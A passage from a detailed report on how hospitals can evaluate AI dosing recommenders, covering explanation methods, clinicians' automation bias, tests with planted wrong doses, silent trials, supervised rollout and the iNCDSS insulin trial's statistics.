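Here $N$ is the set of $n$ inputs, and $f(S)$ is the model's average dose when it has only the inputs in $S$. Suppose a model recommends an average of 3 units of insulin with no information, 5 given only the patient's high glucose, 4 given only the patient's steroid use, and 7 given both. Glucose adds 2 units if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 2.5. Steroids add 1 or 2, so their share is 1.5. The screen would show a starting dose of 3, plus 2.5 for glucose and 1.5 for steroids.

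Those numbers correctly describe the model, but they don't show that 7 units would be good for the patient. If clinicians at the training hospital routinely gave patients on steroids too much insulin, a model that learned to copy them would produce the same explanation, and a doctor would find it convincing because steroids do raise glucose. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, warns that these explanations approximate the model, do not describe causes, and can be unstable. Evidence that a dose works has to come from a trial or a sound causal analysis.

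Different methods can also explain the same model differently. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to an insulin model in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. SHAP found no significant link between the patient's age and the dose, and integrated gradients found none for kidney function. Their own method, which also measures how inputs act together, found both links. The researchers take this as a sign that their method is better, because both factors should matter medically. But one of those factors may not have affected the model's doses.

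The researchers then added medical rules to the explanation method without changing the dosing model. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3, and glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original explanation, this combination counted toward lowering the next dose. With the new rules, it counted toward raising the dose, which makes medical sense, but the recommended dose stayed the same. Across 40 cases, the share of explanation items that experts judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. If the model was in fact lowering doses for a bad reason, the improved explanation would hide the fault.

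### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

The most realistic test of dosing advice took place in a simulated intensive care unit with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 doctors each treated six patients with sepsis. They chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw the advice of a fictional AI tool, and chose again. A third of the recommendations were dangerously high or low. When asked whether they would stop the tool if it were about to give its dose automatically, the doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones.

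The 92% figure for unsafe doses in the paper's abstract includes doctors who only asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior would have stopped the dose.

Suppose 2% of a tool's recommendations are unsafe. At the rates in the simulation, for every 1,000 recommendations, clinicians would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe doses and miss the other three. They would also stop about 284 of the 980 safe doses, so most of their objections would be to safe doses, which could make them less inclined to object. Spotting unsafe doses could also be harder on a real ward than in the simulation, where the errors were extreme and the doctors had no time pressure.

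Clinicians did much worse in a test of diagnosis and treatment advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through an online panel. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, even though they trusted them less than the correct ones by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale. They rejected 16% of the correct ones. Diagnosis is not most nurses' job, so the 50% rate may not apply to nurses who adjust insulin every day.

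Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI tool. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A dosing tool that is usually right would build trust in the same way.

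These rates differ partly because the studies count different errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, puts automation bias at about 7%, counting only errors that participants would probably not have made without the AI. The other rates include errors that clinicians might have made anyway.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Supporters of explanations expect them to expose bad reasoning, while critics expect any explanation to make advice more persuasive. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found evidence for both views. Explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but they sometimes made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

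Some of the favourable studies are inconclusive. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so anything that persuaded clinicians to follow it would improve their accuracy. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that clinicians accepted advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP or no explanation, but accepting more advice is an improvement only if the advice is right.

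In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 sepsis patients each. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, other doctors' doses, the AI Clinician's dose, or its dose with a list of the most influential inputs. The AI's dose shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL an hour without the explanation and 85 mL an hour with it. Vasopressor prescriptions shifted by an average of 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. The doctors' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they followed the advice. Since nobody knows the right doses for these patients, the study can't show whether either kind of advice improved the prescriptions.

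Eye-tracking in the simulation study gave similar results. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports usable data from 19 of the 38 doctors. Their gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the dose was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For each explanation, the average was 94 times with an unsafe dose and 75 with a safe one. This 25% increase was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real one. The doctors also didn't look back at the patient's chart or monitor any more after an unsafe dose, which is a good reason to put the key readings next to the recommendation.

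He and colleagues ran the only one of these experiments to test insulin doses. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients without help, then with the tool's dose, then with its dose and an explanation:

| | No help | Tool's dose | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from specialists' dose (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. Practice may also account for some of the improvement, because the clinicians saw the same patients in every round, at least a week apart. In ten further cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the explanations with scrambled ones. The benefit, measured by a score combining accuracy and confidence, shrank or reversed, and junior clinicians were especially vulnerable.

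Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested how correct and wrong advice affected 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants. Experts scored each choice from 0 to 1. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with correct advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. When the wrong advice came with a list of influential features of the patient's history, they averaged 0.262, significantly worse than with no advice. They averaged 0.298 when wrong advice came with no explanation, so the results show that listing the features didn't protect clinicians from the error, but don't establish that it made their choices worse.

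Explanations can fail to correct clinicians' errors even when they reveal a model's faults. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave some clinicians deliberately biased AI models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, clinicians' accuracy didn't recover even though the explanations highlighted irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

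The critics have the stronger case on lists of influential inputs. In the experiments with wrong advice, the lists did not reliably help clinicians reject it, and in the insulin study confidence rose more clearly than accuracy. Clinicians may still want explanations, and developers can use them to find faults in a model, but a hospital shouldn't count them as a safeguard against wrong doses. Showing the glucose reading, its time and the patient's name is more promising because a nurse can check each at the bedside. But none of these experiments tested that kind of display, so a hospital would have to test its own.

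### Other ways to prevent mistakes

*Giving several options.* Sivaraman and colleagues found little evidence that offering doctors a choice of treatments encourages independent thinking. They gave 228 critical-care doctors up to six complex sepsis cases each, and five experts had rated every possible treatment.

| What the doctors saw | Chose a top-rated treatment |
|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% |
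| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

Doctors who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but their advantage over doctors with no advice could be due to chance (p = 0.077). If they had always followed the recommendation, only 31.8% of their choices would have been top-rated. Many improved on bad advice by choosing a similar treatment, such as the same fluid with a different vasopressor plan. This works if the advice is nearly right, but it can be dangerous if the advice is far off. For example, if the right insulin dose is 2 units and the tool recommends 20, a nurse who starts at 2 and moves a third of the way towards 20 gives 8 units, four times the right dose.

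*Showing uncertainty.* A range of 0 to 6 units gives a better warning than a single figure of 3. But the software calculates the range from the same inputs as the dose, so a glucose reading from the wrong patient can produce a narrow range around the wrong dose. The range can also be too narrow for some groups, as the warfarin model's was for Black patients.

Jia and colleagues proposed that early studies ask clinicians for their own dose before showing the tool's recommendation, and the simulation study did this too. This records an independent judgement, but every participant in the simulation did it, so the results don't show whether it prevents errors. It would also mean 24 extra entries a day for a patient on hourly insulin. A hospital could limit it to the first recommendation and to large changes. The tool should not use the clinician's answer as an input. Lopez, Everett and colleagues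 (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, show that such input can make an AI system's recommendations better or worse.

*Requiring a second check.* If two people each miss 17% of unsafe doses, and their mistakes are independent, about 3% get past both. In practice, more may get through because both people may be relying on the same wrong glucose reading. A second check is much more useful if it brings new information, such as a repeat test or a look at the pump. The second person can also persuade the first to accept an unsafe dose. In the simulation, the nurse followed a script and argued for the AI's unsafe dose, and two junior doctors who had planned to stop it changed their minds.

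*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding uncertain advice reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but led clinicians to miss more cases of disease. With a dosing tool, staff could mistake a blank screen for a sign that the current dose is fine. The screen should instead show that there is no recommendation, give the reason and direct staff to the ward protocol.

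Teaching clinicians about AI errors is sensible but not enough. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with planted errors still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct advice.

### Why a high acceptance rate can mislead

The acceptance rate depends on how often the tool is right and on how well clinicians tell good advice from bad. If the tool is right with probability $p$, and clinicians accept a share $a_R$ of right recommendations and $a_W$ of wrong ones, the acceptance rate is

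$$A=p\,a_R+(1-p)\,a_W$$

Two hospitals can have the same rate for opposite reasons:

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 893 of 950 | 630 of 700 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 7 of 50 | 270 of 300 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |

A hospital with a poor tool can report a higher acceptance rate than one with a good tool and careful staff, if its own staff accept nine recommendations in ten whether they are right or wrong. Insulin trials that report acceptance rates, such as the roughly 70% that Wang and colleagues recorded when endocrinologists first reviewed their tool's regimens, therefore need separate evidence that the doses were right.

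The acceptance rate can also rise because a tool is right more often, without any change in users' judgement. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, where just over half of the recommendations were wrong, participants accepted 66% overall. With a tool that was right 95% of the time, the same participants would accept 82% if they accepted right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before.

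Low acceptance isn't necessarily a sign of careful judgement either. The simulated tool in the antidepressant study would have scored 0.667 on its own, but clinicians using it scored 0.356, so they passed up a lot of good advice.

Recording the clinician's first dose makes acceptance easier to interpret. A nurse who was already planning to give 2 units and then accepts a recommendation of 2 hasn't been influenced by the tool. If the first dose is different from the recommendation, the influence is

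$$\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{first dose}}{\text{recommended dose}-\text{first dose}}$$

A nurse who plans to give 5 units, sees a recommendation of 2 and gives 4 has moved a third of the way toward the recommendation. An acceptance rate would miss this effect because it would count the dose as an override.

### Testing a display with planted errors

The most direct test is to plant wrong doses in simulated cases and see which clinicians notice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends this kind of simulation for training clinicians, but it can also test a display. Each nurse or doctor could work through 20 cases, two of them with a wrong dose at an unpredictable point. The errors should come from the hazard table, such as another patient's glucose, an old reading or a weight in the wrong unit. Some should be moderate, since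 those are the hardest to notice.

Errors should be fairly rare when the display is tested with staff. A third of the recommendations were unsafe in the intensive-care simulation, and over half were wrong in the study by Choudhury and colleagues. Staff who see that many errors may become more suspicious than they would be on the ward, which would make the display look safer than it is.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. For a dosing tool, the important combinations are:

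| First dose | Recommended dose | Final dose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The tool caused an error |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The clinician resisted an error |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The tool corrected an error |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The clinician missed good advice |

If the clinician's first dose and the tool's recommendation are both wrong, the tool may have reinforced the clinician's mistake. A comparison group of clinicians who treat the same patients without the tool shows how often such mistakes happen anyway.

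The team should measure how quickly clinicians notice a wrong recommendation, as well as whether they notice it. If a patient needs 2 units of insulin an hour, the tool recommends 8, and a nurse starts the infusion and notices the mistake after 40 minutes, the patient has already received 4 units too many. The team should also time how long clinicians take with correct recommendations, because staff on a busy ward may stop using a display that helps them catch every error but adds two minutes to each hourly dose.

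The team can measure the effect of workload by randomly assigning staff to work with or without interruptions and a time limit, using the same cases for both groups. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group 45 seconds per case but also gave it different cases, so they couldn't separate the effect of the time limit from that of the cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors worse, although the study recorded few instances of the bias.

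Experience may affect whether clinicians seek help when they are unsure. In the intensive-care simulation, junior and senior doctors stopped similar shares of unsafe doses (79% and 83%), but juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. A display that works for juniors when a consultant is nearby may fail at night, so the test should give clinicians only the help they would have on that shift.

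Staff should use the real meter, pump and ordering screen if possible. The thyroid review describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI tool. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and the accuracy of biopsy decisions was 69.8% before the AI's advice and 69.2% after it. Cases with prepared data would not have revealed this problem.

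The hospital should set its limit for missed errors before the test. Suppose the limit is 10%, and 40 staff see two wrong doses each. If they miss 4 of the 80, the miss rate is 5%, but the 95% interval reaches about 12%, so the display hasn't yet passed. Splitting the results into four groups by experience and workload leaves only 20 wrong doses in each. Even a group that caught all 20 could have a true miss rate of about 15%.

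## Silent trials, supervised use and randomised trials

Simulated cases can show whether staff notice a wrong dose, but not what the tool's doses do to patients. To find that out safely, a hospital can introduce the tool in stages: a silent trial, use with a specialist checking every dose, limited use by ordinary ward staff, and a randomised comparison. For an hourly insulin tool, the plan might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

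| Stage | What to measure | Who can stop it | What permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Missing, late or mismatched data; dangerous doses; differences from the doses given | The hospital's safety lead | A usable recommendation in 95% of eligible hours; no wrong-patient data in 300 patients; dangerous doses within the preset limit |
| Specialist checks every dose | First, recommended and final doses; next glucose; reason for each override | The treating clinician for one patient, the safety lead for all | No serious harm traced to the tool; no repeated fault behind the overrides |
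| Limited use on one or two wards | Time in range; low glucose; missed checks, including at night | The same people, plus the nurse in charge | Results as good as when the specialist checked |
| Randomised comparison | Main outcome and harms in both groups | The same people, plus an independent monitoring committee | A confidence interval that excludes the loss the hospital has ruled out |

The team should set these limits before each stage starts, and someone other than the developer should decide whether the tool has met them.

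### What a silent trial can find

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live patients, but the people treating them can't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one that exposed a serious fault in a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The model's score for ranking cases by risk, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.90 on past images. On 523 kidneys in the silent trial it was 0.50, and the model classed every kidney as needing surgery.

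The new patients were younger and more often had a blocked right kidney, so the researchers first adjusted for age and side. That raised the score only to 0.51. The main problem was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images raised the score to 0.84 without any adjustment for age or side. The team then retrained the model and confirmed the improvement in a second silent trial. A dosing tool could fail for a similarly mundane reason, for example if laboratory results arrived an hour later than the research database suggested.

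Silent running can also reveal that developers chose their training patients using information that isn't yet available when the tool makes a recommendation, a fault described in *DEPLOYR*, a paper on installing models in hospital record systems. For example, Wang and colleagues trained RL-DITR, their insulin tool for inpatients with type 2 diabetes, on records that excluded anyone who received insulin for less than two days. When a doctor orders the first dose, nobody knows whether the patient will still need insulin on day two. The live tool will therefore run on patients of a kind missing from its training data.

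The team should look at the results month by month, because a six-month average could hide a data feed that broke in the fourth month. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent test of a length-of-stay model on 1,052 admissions over six months, with results grouped by month.

Workload is worth estimating too. *Accelerating health system innovation*, an account of practice at Duke University's health innovation institute, describes working out the number of alerts per shift and the time each takes to evaluate, even before the silent stage. An insulin tool that made hourly recommendations for each patient on a 20-bed unit could produce 480 a day. If each took one minute to evaluate, staff would spend eight hours a day on them.

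For some drugs, the team can also check whether the tool would have adjusted the dose in the right direction. *A Clinical Prediction Model to Predict Heparin Treatment Outcomes* did this with past records of patients given heparin, a drug that prevents clots. When a blood test showed too little effect, the model had recommended more heparin than the clinicians gave in 72.2% of cases in a US database and 64.7% at a Beijing hospital. When the test showed too much effect, it had recommended less in 80.9% and 76.7% of cases, respectively. So in about a third of the Beijing cases where the dose was too low, the model had recommended no more than the clinicians gave.

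This is a weak test. Undertreated patients have often received low doses, so a rule that recommended the same average dose to everyone could also do well. The team should score that rule alongside the tool.

Hospitals have no standard method for silent evaluation. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals put AI tools into use, found that methods still vary widely.

### What a silent trial cannot show

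A silent trial can't show the effect of doses that nobody gave. Suppose a patient's glucose is 150 mg/dL, the tool's hidden recommendation is 2 units of insulin, and the nurse gives 5. An hour later, glucose is 110. After 2 units, it might have fallen only to 135, or it might have risen.

The problem grows with each hour. The tool's next recommendation is for a patient whose glucose is now 110 because of the nurse's dose. If the tool recommended slightly too little insulin every hour, glucose would climb steadily in a patient given those doses. In a silent trial, the clinicians' doses keep bringing glucose back down, so the effects of the tool's errors can't build up.

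Off-policy evaluation on the new records can estimate those missing results, but it relies on the same assumptions as before and on the same small number of matching patients. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on causal methods for medical AI, recommends both silent trials and off-policy evaluation as preparation for experiments on patients. A silent trial also cannot show how clinicians will respond to the advice, because they never see it.

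### Use with every dose checked

Wang and colleagues tested RL-DITR in stages, working toward its use with patients. They first compared its doses with those of physicians at one hospital. They then took 40 treatment plans from another hospital and asked three experts to choose between the tool's plan and the physician's without knowing which was which. The experts preferred the tool's plan 64.2% of the time, and 65.8% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later. The tool's plans therefore looked sensible to specialists, but no patient had received them.

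Next, endocrinologists reviewed 40 plans at the bedside for 20 patients and used the ones they approved. In a repeat review after more than two weeks of working with the tool, they adopted 77.5% of the plans, more than at first. They may have adopted more because the tool's advice suited the patients, but automation bias can also increase trust.

In the last step, the 16-patient trial, time in range rose from 61.4% in the first 24 hours of treatment to 85.5% in the last 24, while time below 70 mg/dL stayed at just over 1%. The trial had no comparison group, however. The patients had been admitted to get their glucose under control, and they received standard meals and daily attention from specialists, so many would probably have improved without the tool.

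CURATE.AI, a dosing tool developed in Singapore, reached the supervised stage in cancer treatment. It learns from one patient at a time by fitting a curve to that patient's own responses:

$$\text{response}=x_0+x_1c+y\,c^2$$

where $c$ is the dose. It needs at least three doses with their responses. Suppose a tumour marker falls by 10% on the full dose, 14% on 80% of it and 10% on 60%. The curve puts the best dose at 80%. If the third reading had been a fall of 14%, the best dose would be 70%. Three points fit this kind of curve exactly, so they leave no data to check it with, and one noisy reading can change the dose.

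Ten patients with advanced tumours took part in a trial of a dosing tool between 2020 and 2022. *Right patient, right dose, right time* (NUS Medicine, 2025) reports that clinicians accepted 97.2% of the recommended doses, and that some patients received doses about 20% lower on average. Lower doses may mean fewer side effects, but without a comparison group the trial can't show that they controlled the cancer as well as higher doses would have. The high acceptance rate is also less impressive because only three clinicians used the tool, and they had helped to choose its data and dose limits, according to *AI Platform Could Aid Precision Dosing for Multiple Conditions* (Borfitz, 2025).

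The trial's protocol, *Personalised, Rational, Efficacy-Driven Cancer Drug Dosing via an Artificial Intelligence SystEm (PRECISE)*, set green, yellow and red bands in advance for deciding whether to go on to a randomised trial. One question was whether the recommended doses differed substantially from standard ones. Any dosing team should ask this, because a randomised trial has almost nothing to test if the doses are nearly the same.

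A small supervised study can also reveal that a tool doesn't fit its setting. Sumner, Motani and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes*, tried CURATE.AI in outpatients. They recruited 18 of a planned 40 patients, and only three reached the point of receiving recommendations, mainly because doctors rarely changed the doses of stable patients, so the tool had no range of doses to learn from. For one of the three, the tool's final recommendation matched the physician's choice of 7.5 mg of a blood-pressure drug at all four visits, but there was no sign that the tool had influenced the dose.

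Researchers who follow DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of AI decision support, report any changes they made to the tool during the study and how users' behaviour changed with experience. To do this, they need to record the software version and how long the user has been using the tool with every recommendation made during this stage.

Supervision and follow-up also depend on how fast the drug acts. RL-DITR's users had hours to review an insulin plan. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, a modelling study, covers fluid and vasopressor doses during surgery, when blood pressure can collapse in minutes. A supervised trial of such a tool would need an anaesthetist free to check each change immediately, probably in addition to the one running the anaesthetic. A warfarin dose takes days to have its full effect, so the team must follow patients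 after they go home.

### Limited use

At this stage, ordinary ward staff confirm the doses instead of the specialist. The hospital should start with one or two wards and with patients for whom the tool has worked well, then add nights and weekends, when help is harder to find.

An outpatient trial run by Sun Yat-sen University in China shows one way to reduce supervision gradually. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Efficacy and Safety of an Intelligent Insulin-Dosing Decision Support System* describes the trial of 140 adults starting long-acting insulin. In the group using the tool, physicians reviewed doses on day 4 and at weeks 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 24. From week 13, patients who had shown they could check a dose accurately could adjust their own under remote supervision. A glucose reading below the safety threshold, or a dose change above a preset limit, triggered an alert that a nurse had to follow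 up within 24 hours. The trial is complete, but its results do not appear to be public yet.

Requiring a test of skill before granting independence is a good idea. A hospital could do the same with its wards, removing the specialist's check only once a ward's staff have caught enough planted errors.

### The iNCDSS trial

The best randomised evidence for a hospital dosing recommender comes from a trial of iNCDSS, an insulin tool tested by some of the researchers behind RL-DITR. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 inpatients with type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals. For five days, 75 received doses that the tool recommended and a physician confirmed on the morning round. The other 74 received doses chosen by one of three senior endocrinology physicians, each with more than ten years of experience.

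All the patients were in endocrinology wards because their diabetes was poorly controlled. The trial excluded people with:

- acute complications of diabetes, or a body mass index of 45 or more
- severe heart, liver or kidney disease
- severe swelling, infection or circulation problems
- psychiatric illness
- pregnancy, breastfeeding or surgery during the stay

A sensor measured glucose continuously, but physicians set doses using finger-prick tests, and neither they nor the patients used the sensor readings to make decisions. This is a good design because neither group could adjust treatment to improve the sensor results used to evaluate it.

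#### What non-inferiority means

The trial tested whether the tool was non-inferior to the physicians, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. Ying and colleagues chose a margin of 6 percentage points of time in range, or about 86 minutes a day. The tool would pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lay above −6 percentage points.

| | iNCDSS | Senior physicians | Difference (95% interval) |
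|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range, 70–180 mg/dL | 76.4% | 73.6% | +2.7 points (−2.7 to 8.0) |
| Time at 54–70 mg/dL | 3.3% | 3.1% | +0.2 points (−1.3 to 1.8) |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 4.0% | 4.2% | −0.2 points (−2.8 to 2.4) |

The tool passed, but the trial didn't show that it was better, because the interval includes zero. The same result would have failed with a margin of 2 points. A hospital therefore has to decide whether it would accept a loss of 6 points, as well as check whether the trial met its target.

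A weakness of non-inferiority trials is that they are easier to pass when the two groups receive similar treatment. If physicians had overridden half of the recommendations, both groups would have received mostly physicians' doses, but physicians adopted 752 of 760 recommendations (98.9%). The result was also similar among the 136 patients who completed the trial as planned.

The trial had less statistical power than planned. The planners assumed a standard deviation of 12 points, which by the usual formula requires about 63 patients in each group. The actual standard deviation was close to 17, which would require about 120 in each group. If the tool and the physicians had been equally good, a trial of this size would have had only about a 58% chance of passing. The result is still valid, but a hospital planning a similar trial should use the larger standard deviation.

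#### Harms and limits

No patient in either group had ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, or a glucose level below 40 mg/dL. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of patients with readings below 54 or above 360 mg/dL. The only other adverse event in the tool group was a bruise from the glucose sensor.

This safety record is for the tool and the physicians working together. The eight overrides might have made no difference or might have stopped the only dangerous doses. A hospital therefore can't use the trial to justify giving the tool's doses without a check.

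The results also don't apply to the patients who are hardest to dose. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study stress-induced high glucose, steroid treatment or nutrition support. A follow-up trial in general wards has a target of 140 patients, and Clinical Trials Finder's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards* lists it as recruiting since April 2024. But it excludes patients who have major heart or abdominal surgery, are severely ill or take more than a low dose of steroids, according to FindATrial's *AI-assisted insulin management for type 2 diabetes patients in hospitals*. Even a good result would therefore provide little evidence about insulin dosing after a heart bypass.

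Ying and colleagues reported the trial under CONSORT, the general guideline for randomised trials. Its extension for AI, CONSORT-AI, also covers the software version, the handling of missing or poor-quality inputs, and the analysis of the tool's errors. A team following CONSORT-AI must decide before the trial how to handle a missing glucose reading. The safest choice is to use the ward protocol for that dose and keep the patient in the tool's group for the analysis. Excluding such patients would overstate how well the tool will perform on a ward with missing readings.

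### Severe harms that a small trial can miss

None of the 75 patients treated with iNCDSS had a severe episode of low glucose. By the $3/n$ rule used earlier for patient groups, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. The rule approximates the rate $p$ at which the chance of seeing no episodes in 75 patients would be 5%:

$$(1-p)^{75}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/75}\approx3.9\%$$

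In a hospital that treated 1,000 similar patients a year, up to 39 could therefore have severe episodes. For the 16 patients in the RL-DITR trial, the same calculation gives a limit of 17%. Counting the 760 recommendations instead of the 75 patients would make the limit misleadingly low, because one patient's doses are not independent of each other.

Ruling out a severe-episode rate above 1% takes about 300 patients without an episode, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000. A trial comparing two groups needs roughly 2,300 patients in each for an 80% chance of detecting that a tool doubles the rate from 1% under usual care to 2%.

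In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) reviewed seven randomised trials and found no increase in severe low glucose or other serious events. They conclude that these tools are safe but describe the trials as small and short. Trials this small and short would usually show no increase even if a tool doubled a rare risk.

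Milder events can partly substitute for severe ones because they are more common. In the iNCDSS trial, the interval for time spent with glucose at 54–70 mg/dL excludes an increase of more than 1.8 percentage points, or about 26 minutes a day. This result is reassuring about slightly excessive daily doses, but it provides little evidence about a rare fault, such as a tenfold dose caused by a lost decimal point, because such a fault could leave the average almost unchanged.

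### What to compare the tool with

Matching senior specialists is an achievement, but most hospital patients on insulin don't have a senior endocrinologist choosing each dose. If ordinary care is worse than specialist care, iNCDSS might improve it, though the trial didn't test this.

Comparing a tool with usual care answers that question, but the two groups' care can differ in more than the doses. In the Sun Yat-sen trial, physicians adjusted the comparison group's insulin at weeks 4, 8, 12 and 24. The algorithm group got a recommendation every three days at first and then weekly, and had more contact with nurses. If that group did better, the reason could be the algorithm, the more frequent adjustments or the extra contact with nurses.

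A simple protocol is the best test of whether machine learning adds anything. Wang and colleagues give one for long-acting insulin, based on glucose before breakfast:

| Glucose before breakfast (mg/dL) | Change in dose (units) |
|---|---|
| Below 80 | −2 |
| 80–109 | 0 |
| 110–139 | +2 |
| 140–179 | +4 |
| 180 or more | +6 |

RL-DITR beat rules like these on past records, but neither its 16-patient trial nor the iNCDSS trial had a comparison group dosed by such rules. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a trial in which ABC4D, an insulin calculator that adapts to each user, did no better than a simpler one that doesn't adapt. Users accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's recommendations and 93.5% of the simpler calculator's.

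The comparison also affects what counts as success. It may be enough for the tool to do no worse if the alternative is a senior specialist's time, but it should have to do better than a dosing table that fits on a card, because the hospital will be paying to install, check and maintain it.

### Randomising patients or wards

Randomising individual patients requires the fewest patients and balances the groups well, but the same staff may treat both groups. A doctor who sees the tool recommend less insulin for one patient may also reduce the dose for the next, who is supposed to be getting usual care. This makes the groups more alike, which is a particular problem in a non-inferiority trial, where similar results count in the tool's favour.

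Randomising whole wards reduces this problem, but patients on the same ward tend to have similar results because they share staff and routines. The required number of patients increases by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of patients per ward and $\rho$ measures how alike they are. With 20 patients per ward and $\rho=0.05$, the factor is 1.95, so a trial that needed 240 patients would need about 470, on at least 24 wards. A trial with one ward in each group can't separate the effect of the tool from the difference between the wards, however many patients it includes.

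Wards can also alternate between the tool and usual care, as hospitals alternated vasopressin strategies each month in VASSPR. Each ward then serves as its own control. But staff can't unlearn what they learned from the tool, so this design suits a fixed threshold better than a tool that changes how people think about doses.

Whichever method it chooses, the team should also plan to compare results by patient group, because the overall result of a non-inferiority trial could hide poorer performance in one group, as COAG's did.

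### When a monitored rollout is enough

Some hospitals would prefer to introduce a tool gradually and watch the results. *AI as an intervention* points out that randomised trials are expensive, and they can also be slow. The iNCDSS trial enrolled its first patients in October 2021 and was published in May 2025. A developer might have replaced the software several times in between. Trials also exclude many of the patients the tool will be used on, and they are rarely large enough to detect rare harms. A rollout to thousands of patients can include more of those patients and detect rarer harms.

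It is hard to tell whether a dosing tool caused the changes seen after its rollout. Glucose control may improve because the hospital hired more nurses or started measuring glucose more often. Comparing recommendations that clinicians accepted with those they overrode doesn't solve this, because they may override more often for sicker patients. Observational studies had favoured starting vasopressin earlier, but VASSPR, a later randomised trial, found no significant benefit. Hospitals may also monitor their tools less well in practice than they planned. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire their models.

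*DEPLOYR* describes a stronger method for tools whose recommendations appear only above a threshold. If staff see an insulin recommendation only when glucose is above 180 mg/dL, the team can compare patients at 178 with patients at 182, who should be similar apart from the recommendation. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, and those at 300 may respond quite differently.

A monitored rollout is reasonable when the software follows a protocol already tested in trials and its doses stay close to what staff would have given. The main risks are then faults in the data, the display and the calculation, which careful monitoring can find. A tool that learned a new policy needs a randomised trial if its doses differ enough from usual care to help or harm patients, or if the hospital is adopting it for a claimed benefit. GLUCOSE needs such a trial because some of its doses were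 far from what clinicians had given.

A hospital can often introduce the tool and run a randomised trial at the same time. If it can install the tool on only two wards a month, it can choose their order at random. The wards still waiting then serve as a fair comparison, as long as the analysis accounts for changes over time. Every ward eventually gets the tool unless early results are bad enough to stop the rollout.

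## Testing for and detecting changes in hospital practice

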